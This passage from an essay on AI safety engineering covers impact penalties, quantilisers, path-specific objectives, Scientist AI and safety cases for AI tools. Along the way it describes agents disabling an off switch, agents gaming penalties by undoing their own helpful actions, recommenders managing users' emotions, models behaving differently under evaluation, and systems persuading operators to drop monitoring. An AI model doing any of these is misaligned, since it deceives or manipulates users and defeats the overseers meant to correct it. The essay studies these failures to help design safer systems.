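*Attainable utility preservation*, by Alexander Turner and co-authors, replaces situations with goals. The designers give the agent a set of extra goals, and $Q_i(s, a)$ is how well it could achieve goal i after taking action a in situation s. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, $a_0$:

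$$\sum_i |Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, a_0)|.$$

The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so an agent also pays for becoming more able to achieve the extra goals.

Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in *gridworlds*, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, an agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it got stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route left it movable. Without a penalty, the agent took the shortest route. With either measure as the penalty, it took the longer one. A simpler penalty, which depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, failed because every push made that impossible and so received the same penalty.

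In another test, the agent could disable its off switch. With doing nothing as the baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility measures did not prevent this when they counted only losses. Counting gains as well prevented it, but Krakovna and colleagues note that doing so can also discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

These tests were easier than any real application would be. The agents had a perfect simulator for computing the do-nothing baselines. For each penalty, the researchers also tried eight weights and kept the one that did best on a true performance score the agents never saw. If designers had such a score, they could train the system on it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still describes these measures as limited to relatively simple environments, because they require the situation to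 be observable. That is a particular problem for an AI tool that talks to people, because part of the situation is what those people think, which the tool can't observe directly.

### Penalties on language models

Overman and Bayati avoid this by replacing the computed options with ratings from other models. They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can do better by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each action was, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each rated the actions on one ethical concern, such as harm or honesty. An action's distance was the total difference between its five ratings and those of the least harmful action available.

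Their method also sets λ automatically. After each step, λ changes by 0.1 times the difference between the harm done and a target rate. If the target is 10%, one avoidable violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so λ holds steady when about one step in ten includes a violation. These are the averages for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
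|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about 40% without visibly reducing reward. The strictest target removed most of the benefit of letting the model choose. Rewards varied a lot between runs, so the difference between 54.0 and 55.5 is not meaningful.

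The result depends on noticing harm soon after it happens. In the games, another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for violations at each step. A drift in someone's opinions over a year of conversations gives no comparable signal, and a judge that missed it would let λ fall. Overman and Bayati add that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

Researchers can also measure what an agent will give up to avoid a side effect when its objective doesn't penalize that effect. *HarvestBench* (2026) shows language-model agents an animal in their path and what they would lose by sparing it. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. A model's restraint therefore depends on who or what gets hurt, so a good result for one kind of harm may not carry over to another.

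### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers can also limit how far a system's outputs stray from those of a policy they trust, without measuring W. A *quantiliser*, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the outputs that the trusted policy might produce. In the formula from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the quantiliser divides the trusted policy's probability for each of these outputs by q. So if the trusted policy gives a disastrous reply one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 gives it at most one time in 100,000.

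*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe even if nobody has checked the apples, whereas a system that optimised as hard as possible might choose among only bad ones. But it is unclear where a trusted policy would come from. It is also hard to choose q, because lowering it seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

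A quantiliser limits the size of a directed side effect but doesn't change its direction. In the earlier model, with a correlation of 0.3 between scores and effects, picking the best of 1,000 outputs moved W by 0.97 standard deviations. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks outputs that score 1.75 standard deviations above average, so it moves W by about 0.53 standard deviations. This barely changes as the number of candidates grows. Over 100 choices for the same user, that is still a shift of about half a point in one direction on a five-point scale.

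Developers of language models already use a related limit. When they train a model on ratings, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, $\pi_0$, so that training maximises

$$E[U(\pi)] - \beta \, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, but applied to the model's outputs instead of people's opinions. It is an average, so a model can occasionally give a very unusual reply with only a small penalty. Suppose the original model gives a certain reply one time in a million, and the trained model gives it one time in a hundred. The divergence is only about 0.08. If the reward overrates that reply by 1,000 points, the average reward rises by about 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that the penalty does not fix *heavy-tailed* errors in the reward, where a few errors are enormous. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 could give the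 reply in this example at most one time in 100,000.

The starting model can also be a weak anchor because it learned to predict what people write, so it is only a model of a trusted policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show theoretically in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a predictor is not a reliable way to control an advanced agent. When they trained a language model further, they found some evidence that this matters in practice, though they consider today's systems too weak to fail in exactly the way their theory describes.

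Keeping a system close to a trusted policy also preserves any effects that policy already has. If the starting model summarises strikes with a slight liberal slant, a summariser that stays close to it will probably have a similar slant.

### Restricting the outputs and the audience

Designers can also restrict a system's outputs. Armstrong and O'Rourke's work on oracles includes a *low-bandwidth* design, which can send only a small amount of information, for example by choosing from a short list of answers. In the same model, choosing among 10 approved outputs instead of 1,000 roughly halves the expected effect, provided the approved outputs are not themselves biased.

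Restricting the audience can also reduce a system's effects. If the platform whose forecasts doubled a video's viewing had promoted the video to only half its users, the feedback would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, and weekly viewing would have settled at about 13,300 hours instead of 20,000.

These restrictions are useful for AI tools because impact measures work poorly when a tool affects the world mainly through its answers. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a coherent message is strong evidence that someone switched the AI on, so a strict impact penalty might keep the AI silent. They suggest leaving the content of the message out of the penalty. The penalty would still discourage the AI from affecting the world in other ways, but they stress that this doesn't make the message safe. For a chatbot that can only write to its users, the exemption covers nearly everything the users might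 worry about.

Another suggestion also limits the message. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random choice replaces its advice if the start signal fails. The designers assess the AI's impact only among the cases where the recommended stock beats all the others. The AI can then make a good recommendation more likely, but it is penalized if the world after its good advice differs in other ways from the world after a lucky random choice, which had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening anyway.

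Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that many low-impact systems could have a large impact together. If a voter uses 50 apps, and each moves her opinion by 0.02 points in the same direction, her opinion moves a full point even though every app meets a strict limit on its own effect.

### How the penalty creates a control incentive

A penalty on W makes W part of the objective. As Carey points out, this gives the system a control incentive on W, because it now scores better by keeping W close to the baseline. In the diagram, the penalty adds an arrow from W to the objective, which completes a path from the output through W to the objective.

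Penalising a system's effects can give it an incentive to influence people that it didn't have before. The recommender's users click on alarming headlines whatever their views, so their fear was only a side effect. If the designers penalise changes in fear, the recommender gains by managing how frightened its users are. Quantilisation and limits on outputs don't create this incentive, because neither adds users' fear to the objective.

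The incentive can work against the user. Suppose the designers freeze the baseline at her level of worry last week, when she was calm, and set λ at 1 click. Today her neighbours tell her about a flood warning, and she becomes worried. An ordinary post gets 0.5 clicks and leaves her worried, so it scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A post that plays down the flood gets 0.4 clicks and has an even chance of calming her, so it scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The recommender shows her the second post because it scores higher.

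Now suppose the baseline is how worried she would be today if the app had shown her ordinary posts. She would be worried, so the ordinary post scores 0.5 and the soothing one still scores −0.1. The recommender no longer plays down the flood. But if she uses the app to look up a flood map and learns that her street is safe, her relief counts as damage under the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues observed the first problem in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's task was to reach a goal square, which took the same number of steps whether or not it took the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 meant ideal behaviour and 0 meant interfering, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state. That state could not be restored once the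 customer ate the sushi, so these agents took the dish off the belt.

When agents' effects were measured against a world in which they did nothing, they left the sushi alone, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. But this baseline caused a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. In another gridworld, a belt carried a vase towards a drop, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, several of the penalised agents took it off the belt, collected the reward, and put it back. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on this task. A tutoring system with a similar penalty on its pupil's beliefs would gain by confusing her after she passed the exam.

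Krakovna and colleagues recommend a remedy, *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalised once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it later. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility did well in the sushi, vase and box tests. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory* (2025) uses the same baseline for the same reason, and penalises only harmful effects.

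Stepwise inaction has its own gaps. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is compared with a crash. The choice of distance measure also matters more with stepwise inaction. If the penalty is the square of each change, moving an opinion by one point in a single step gives a penalty of 1, but moving it by 0.01 points a hundred times gives a total penalty of only 0.01.

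It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a chatbot that someone has asked for help, since a refusal can leave the user worse off than a careful answer. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 blog post in which Vanessa Kosoy compares an agent's performance with that of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. A similar baseline could be used to measure influence. A company would then compare its chatbot's effect on users with that of a human adviser. The comparison is reasonable only if the adviser is good, because a pushy adviser would make the standard too lenient.

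### Choosing between a penalty and a path-specific objective

Carey compares the two remedies using a content recommender. If the worry is that it might deliberately manipulate people's preferences, he favours a path-specific objective. Users can then still discover new interests, which designers may welcome as long as the AI isn't manipulating them. But if politically motivated creators are drawing users into extremism, designers may want the recommender to resist this by suppressing the content. In that case, they would use the penalty because it creates a control incentive.

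The barging agent shows the same contrast. If the person ended up in the river by accident, the path-specific objective let the agent take the short path, whereas a penalty measured against the person's original position would reward it for pulling them out, if it could. Anyone who cares about the person would prefer the penalty. It would be much less welcome in a recommender, where it would reward pulling users back to their old tastes.

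The two remedies treat the earlier examples differently:

| Situation | Path-specific objective | Penalty for changing W |
|---|---|---|
| A cub at the zoo makes a user fond of pandas | Shows her pandas | Gains by putting her off pandas, if the baseline is her old opinion |
| Indifferent users click on the first panda post 55% of the time | Makes 55% of users fond of pandas | Makes none fond of them, if λ is above 3.2 |
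| Creators post extremist content that users find interesting | May recommend it | Suppresses it, if λ is high enough |
| A pupil asks a tutor to explain algebra | Gives no credit for what she learns | Charges for what she learns |

Neither remedy suits the tutor, because its job is to change what the pupil knows. Its designers have to specify which changes are good, or apply either remedy only to other variables, such as the pupil's confidence in working without the tutor.

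A penalty is most appropriate when the designers can justify protecting the baseline value of W and expect other people or side effects to push W away from it. Few people would object to a system that discourages violent extremism. But a system that keeps voters with the party they supported last year would be worse than one with no incentive to influence their votes, and a more capable system would keep them there more effectively.

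Carey suggests a penalty that compares the distributions of opinions under the two policies, so designers needn't estimate what each person would otherwise have thought. But the system could then reduce the penalty in another way. If it had accidentally turned ten supporters of a tax into opponents, it could restore the distribution by turning ten of the original opponents into supporters, though twenty people would then have changed their minds.

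Designers can also combine a penalty with a path-specific objective. In the example where users click on the first panda post 55% of the time, a penalty alone has to exceed 3.2 clicks for each changed opinion. If a path-specific objective first removes the benefit of changing opinions, the panda posts lead by only 0.19 clicks, and a penalty of about 0.35 is enough. With a frozen baseline, the recommender also gains λ, the penalty per changed opinion, for each user it stops from changing her mind for her own reasons. The smaller penalty makes that incentive about nine times weaker.

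## Which property the safety case for a tool needs

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. The writer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together imply it, and gives evidence for each. A critic can try to show that one of the smaller claims is false, or that the system could be unsafe even if all of them were true.

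Suppose a company wants to offer its news summariser to two million people in the month before an election. The company's main claim is that the summariser will not move any party's share of their votes by more than a tenth of a percentage point, or 2,000 votes. To support this claim, the company could argue that the summariser has no incentive to change votes, or that its effect on votes is small.

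### What the arguments for tools rely on

A map app shows a driver a route and leaves her to decide whether to take it. People who want AI to work like this argue that a system with no goals of its own has no reason to deceive anyone, gather power or resist shutdown. Their opponents reply that answers also affect the world, and that users can turn a tool into an agent.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, accept both replies and still favour tools. They propose Scientist AI, a system that develops theories to explain data and uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. They describe an agent as having intelligence, *affordances* (ways to act on the world) and *goal-directedness*, which means that it prefers some outcomes to others. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers that worry them most, such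 as humans losing control of it. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only affordance would be to give its best probability estimate.

Being goal-directed in this sense is close to having an incentive. A classifier that learns to give accurate probabilities has no preference about the world, but Bengio and his co-authors say that a classifier does have one if its designers artificially give double weight to one category. So their argument relies mainly on the system having no incentive to influence the world. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective (2025)* describes this approach as an architectural bet, in which developers direct growing capabilities into explanation and prediction instead of open-ended agency.

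Other approaches rely on keeping the system's effects small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that earlier researchers on oracles mostly tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. Containment is meant to work even if the system has goals. A narrow agent, such as software that drives a car, pursues a goal but may know too little, and have too few ways to act, to cause a catastrophe.

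The objection about users applies even to Scientist AI. A user could write a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal and carries out each answer. The predictor would still have no goals, but the predictor and the program together would behave like an agent. The 2025 proposal therefore adds a safety filter and stresses that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties.

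### A forecaster with no stake in the outcome

The 2026 paper sets out how to train such a predictor. The training must be *consequence-invariant*, which means it never rewards the predictor for what happens after people see its answers. The developers score the predictor on a fixed set of data, and never choose between versions based on the versions' effects on the world. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, where Bengio works on the design, gives the example of a footballer who has to predict how Brazil will do in the World Cup while playing for Brazil. He can guarantee he is right by predicting a loss and throwing the game. A predictor that never gains from the result of a match has no such reason to influence it.

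In one of the paper's examples, a counter moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor publishes any chance of a step to the right between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor with a goal could steer the counter without ever making a mistake.

Left and right are mirror images in this example, and nothing in the past favours either. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two sides alike. Let b(z) be the amount by which its forecast of a step to the right exceeds 50% when the counter is at z. Then

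$$b(-z) = -b(z).$$

Such a predictor can't steer the counter to +10 from every position, because it would have to push it right at both −5 and +5. But Bengio and his co-authors point out that it could pull the counter towards 0 from both sides.

It could also push the counter away from 0. Suppose the forecast is 75% whenever the counter is to the right of 0, 25% whenever it is to the left, and 50% at 0. These forecasts obey the formula and are accurate. A counter that starts at +10 will be near +60 on average after 100 steps, and one that starts at −10 will be near −60. If the counters were people's political opinions, the predictor would polarise the population without favouring either side. A predictor that always forecast 50% would be just as accurate, and on average it would leave people where they started.

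In the Scientist AI design, a program outside the predictor chooses between forecasts that would all come true. It uses criteria that people wrote and can audit, such as the lowest predicted chance of a particular harm. The designers therefore still have to decide which effects are harmful, even with consequence-invariance.

### What an argument from incentives has to add

Suppose the company shows that its summariser's objective doesn't depend on readers' votes. To reach its main claim, it still has to show four more things:

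- Readers' votes are stable, so a summariser that isn't trying to change them is unlikely to do harm.
- The summaries that score best don't happen to favour one party.
- The trained model pursues the objective that the company analysed.
- Neither the users nor the company's own choices between versions bring the incentive back.

Strictly, a tendency to favour one party is a failure of stability, but it is worth listing separately because the company can look for it directly by comparing the summaries the system picks with random candidates.

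Bengio and his co-authors try to prove something like the claim about the trained model. They call a predictor *dangerous* if using it, with its safety filter on, raises the chance of a named harm by more than a set amount. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that have about the same training error. Let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

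$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \leq C \cdot R.$$

For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. But nobody can compute R or C directly in practice, so the result depends on arguments that both are small.

The argument about R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 healthy users. The predictor might have to pass 100 dangerous replies for each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made each of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made them all would be $10^{-20000}$.

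This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network uses the same weights for every answer, so its mistakes can share a cause. If one predictor in 1,000 underestimated the risk of flattering distressed people, it might make all 10,000 mistakes, and R would be at least about one in 1,000. The design partly addresses this by requiring training to include questions about harm. Such a widespread mistake would then raise the training error, and further training would tend to correct it, but only if the data contain enough information to reveal the mistake. The theorem measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, and that conclusion could be wrong.

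The argument for consequence-invariance is that training which never rewards consequences does not directly favour dangerous predictors. That seems plausible, but according to the paper, consequence-invariance is difficult to verify from a system's behaviour. A reviewer would need access to the training process.

To support the claim about users and versions, the company could restrict which programs people can connect to the summariser and commit in writing to how it will choose updates. Under the 2026 paper's rules, developers may not choose between versions by their errors after release, but they may add later events to the data for a new training run. That permission matters because the video platform's forecasts doubled viewing through repeated refits, without any incentive to influence it. Scientist AI is supposed to model the release of each prediction as a cause of later events, so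 that it can separate its own influence from other causes. An ordinary predictor that treats the new records as facts unaffected by its predictions can't do this.

### Stability

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* explains stability by analogy with computer systems. A *secure* system withstands deliberate attacks, while a *safe* one withstands ordinary use. Making people type "Delete my_repo" before a website deletes a project makes the site safer, because few people type those words by accident, but not more secure, because an attacker can type them too. Requiring a secret password would make it both safer and more secure.

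*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* recommends removing an agent's incentive to influence a variable when the variable can withstand ordinary actions but not deliberate manipulation. People's preferences might be an example, if ordinary recommendations would do no harm but a determined manipulator could change them. Without the incentive, the agent has no reason to manipulate the variable, and the variable is stable enough to withstand the agent's other actions.

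The analogy also shows how stability can fail. If a text-completion tool learns to fill in "Delete my_repo" because this saves users typing, projects will start to disappear even though nobody is attacking the site. The confirmation step protects projects from random typing, but not from a tool that has learned the phrase.

A single example can prove that a variable is unstable. In the simulated recommender, users' interests drifted even when the recommendations were random. Likewise, one well-run trial in which an honest summariser changed how people voted would disprove the company's claim.

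Proving stability is much harder. A system could press the right spots on the puzzle box for innocent reasons, so no delicate variable is stable against every possible behaviour. The paper concludes that stability is contingent, empirical and a matter of degree. The company shouldn't claim that voters' opinions are stable in general, but it could claim that they are stable when people read one accurate summary a day for a month, which it can at least test.

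Even a narrow claim like this leaves a lot of room for harm. Suppose a tester can tell whether a summary is harmful, and she checks 300 random ones and finds none that are. She can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such summaries are harmful, but a summariser that writes 1,000 a day could still produce almost ten harmful ones daily. She should also test the summaries that the system picks, since a random sample of candidates may contain few of those. If the company later lets the system search through more candidates, she should test it again.

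The paper suggests that stability may be reasonable to assume for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward. The case for assuming that political preferences are stable depends on competing influences, so it is weaker if readers replace rival newspapers with language models that have similar biases.

Someone must also decide which variables to protect. The company's safety case covers votes, but the summariser might make readers more afraid of their neighbours without affecting votes. The paper calls choosing the variables a complicated ethical decision, and adds that psychological states such as beliefs are difficult to observe.

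### Arguing from small effects

The company could instead ignore incentives and measure the effect on votes. This needs no diagram, covers side effects, and doesn't depend on what the model is optimizing for.

But nobody can demand that a useful tool have no effect. The summariser should change what people know, and a map app should change which road they take. Even ruling out particular effects can defeat a tool's purpose. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. She would have ordered the food herself without the assistant, so an assistant with no effect on her diet would place the order, even though she wanted its help to eat differently.

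We also can't tell from the size of an effect whether it is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of their conspiracy theory example could also describe influence that seems desirable, such as getting Bob to enjoy exercise he used to hate. A safety case needs a judgement about which changes count as harm, and the measurements can't supply it.

Measuring also requires a very large number of people. In a close two-party race, the company would need about 3.9 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 points, and it has only two million readers. If it asked people beforehand how they intended to vote, and only 5% changed their minds during the month, equally often in each direction, it would need nearly 800,000 in each group. It would then have to withhold the summariser from nearly 800,000 people just to test it. With 39,000 in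 each group and no questions beforehand, it would have the same chance of detecting a shift of one point, which is 20,000 votes and ten times its limit.

The company can't do this for everything the summariser might affect. If it tests 100 other variables at the usual 5% significance level, about five will show an effect by chance. If it tests only the variables it thinks of, it may miss the harmful one.

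A small measured effect is also less reassuring if the system has an incentive to produce a large one. A weak system may not yet know how to change votes, but the next version might. The system may also behave differently during the test. Bengio and his co-authors cite evidence that some models can detect when people are evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. If the summariser has no incentive to change votes, it has less reason to hide its effects, so the company has better grounds to expect trial results to hold after release. If the company enforces its limit by penalising shifts in votes during training, it may create the incentive it wanted to avoid.

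### Adding limits on named harms

A safety case can combine the two arguments. The designers remove the incentive, then limit the system's effects on a few variables they have named. Scientist AI's safety filter, which its designers call a *guardrail*, is one such limit.

LawZero gives the example of a user who enters the statement that following certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55%. Before showing the user this answer, the system estimates how likely a specified harm is if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. Releasing it has a 30% chance of causing harm, so the system returns "no prediction" instead.

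The 2026 paper measures the difference in *log-odds*, where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If H is the harm and c is the context, the system withholds the answer when

$$\text{logit}\,Q(H \mid c, \text{release}) - \text{logit}\,Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold}) \geq \alpha.$$

Q is the predictor's probability and α is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose the harm would have a 1% chance if the system stayed silent and a 30% chance if it answered. The log-odds then rise by 3.75, from −4.60 to −0.85. Log-odds are useful for rare disasters because they change a lot when a small probability increases by a large proportion. Going from one in a million to one in 10,000 raises the log-odds by 4.6, although the probability rises by only about 0.01 percentage points.

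Unlike a penalty during training, this limit gives the predictor no reason to manage people's behaviour, because its training never rewards it for avoiding the harm. The filter does act on consequences, as Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge, but it can only withhold an answer, whereas the penalised recommender could gain by telling a worried user that a flood was nothing to worry about.

The combination still has serious weaknesses:

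- It protects people only from harms that somebody has named. The 2025 proposal suggests withholding predictions that would influence an election. For the news summariser, a literal version of this rule could withhold an accurate report about a candidate's bribes.
- The filter depends on the predictor's own estimates of harm. If the predictor doesn't know that a certain kind of answer is dangerous, the filter lets it through.
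- The comparison assumes that silence is the cautious choice. Someone who asks whether she can safely take two medicines together may come to harm because she gets no answer.
- The formal argument leaves out deliberate misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes and the safety of agents built on the predictor. The news summariser's risks come mostly from honest text that has unwanted effects, which the theorem isn't about.

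The evidence for Scientist AI is also theoretical so far. Bengio and his co-authors specify what the step that prepares the training data must achieve, but they don't give a finished algorithm for it, and they leave empirical tests of several assumptions to future work. LawZero describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and doesn't claim an absolute guarantee.

*AI Safety (2026)* treats such a predictor as one part of a safety case. In its example, an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and a separate layer checks them against safety thresholds before allowing the installation. The paper argues that the whole system also needs independent verification and operational controls. For the news summariser, that could mean an outside body holds the trial data and can suspend the service during the campaign.

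### Four combinations of incentive and effect

The evidence that a safety case needs depends on whether the system has an incentive to influence the world and whether it has an effect on it. In this table, W is the variable that the case is meant to protect.

| | Small effect on W | Large effect on W |
|---|---|---|
| **No incentive to change W** | A spelling checker scored on a fixed word list, where W is users' political views. Check how the developer trains it and chooses updates, and look for any route by which it could affect W. | A program that predicts which pupils will drop out, where W is graduation. Run a randomised trial in schools, and find out which pupils gain and which lose. |
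| **Incentive to change W** | A new recommender that would get more clicks by changing tastes but hasn't learned how, where W is users' tastes. Test stronger versions, repeat the trial after every update, and try to remove the incentive. | A game that sells weapons by matching players with opponents who carry them, where W is players' ranking of the weapons. Remove the incentive, then show in a new trial that the effect has shrunk to an acceptable size. |

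A system can lose either property. The program that predicts dropouts would gain an incentive to influence the world if its developer began selecting versions by this year's results, and the spelling checker might start to affect political views if its developer added suggestions for rewording whole sentences. A safety case should therefore list the changes that would make it invalid.

The evidence a safety case needs also depends on the type of harm. Some harms are unlikely unless a system works towards them over many steps, such as gradually persuading its operators to switch off their monitoring. A short trial would probably miss these, so the safety case relies mainly on evidence that the system has no incentive to influence the world. Other harms can come from a single honest output, as when a hospital withdraws radiotherapy because of an accurate survival prediction. Here the system's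 lack of incentive gives patients almost no protection, and the hospital needs evidence about patient outcomes.

### Harm from many small effects

Limiting the effect of each answer doesn't limit their total effect. Suppose Scientist AI's filter lets through any answer that raises the log-odds of a harm by less than 0.01, and the increases add up. A harm that started with a chance of one in 1,000 could reach nearly 13% after 500 answers and 52% after 700. Bengio and his co-authors recognise this, and say that a real deployment must relate the limit on each answer to a limit on the whole period. The designers could divide a total budget between answers, but with a budget of 0.1 for 700 answers, each answer could raise the log-odds by only about 0.00014, and it is doubtful that any predictor could reliably estimate such small differences.

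The problem is harder when the answers come from many systems. The 2026 paper's guarantee covers one predictor, and the paper leaves open whether it would hold when several interact. In a town where the council, the local newspaper and most employers use AI tools to draft documents and shortlist options, each tool might have no incentive to influence the town and pass a trial showing that it changes few decisions. Yet after ten years, residents could find that nearly all their options come from similar software and that few people remember how to work without it. Nobody would have intended this, and a safety case for any single tool would not have predicted it.

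One reply is that small influences tend to cancel out. The 50 apps each pushed a voter's opinion 0.02 points in the same direction, which moved it one point in total. If each had pushed in a random direction, the total would typically have been about 0.14 points. The reply is therefore weaker the more similar the tools' biases are.

Another reply is that people will notice and correct the problem. They often do when the effect is visible, such as more traffic on residential streets, but they are less likely to notice a gradual change in their own opinions. In the experiment with opinionated writing assistants, few participants noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced.

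Many small influences have also added up to large changes without AI. Drivers pollute a city's air without intending to. Cities have dealt with this partly by measuring the air as well as testing each model of car. A similar approach for AI tools would track measures such as the range of opinions in a population, or how well people can do a task unaided, whichever products they use.

A company can't easily measure or limit the tools' total effect alone. If it tests its own tool on people who already use 49 others, the comparison group uses those 49 too, so the trial can correctly measure the tool's own effect of 0.02 points but not the total. To measure the total, researchers would need people who use none of the tools, and such people may soon be rare and unusual. Researchers could instead introduce the tools at different times in different towns, or start collecting data before most people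 use them. Limiting the total would also require someone with authority over all the companies to divide the limit among them.
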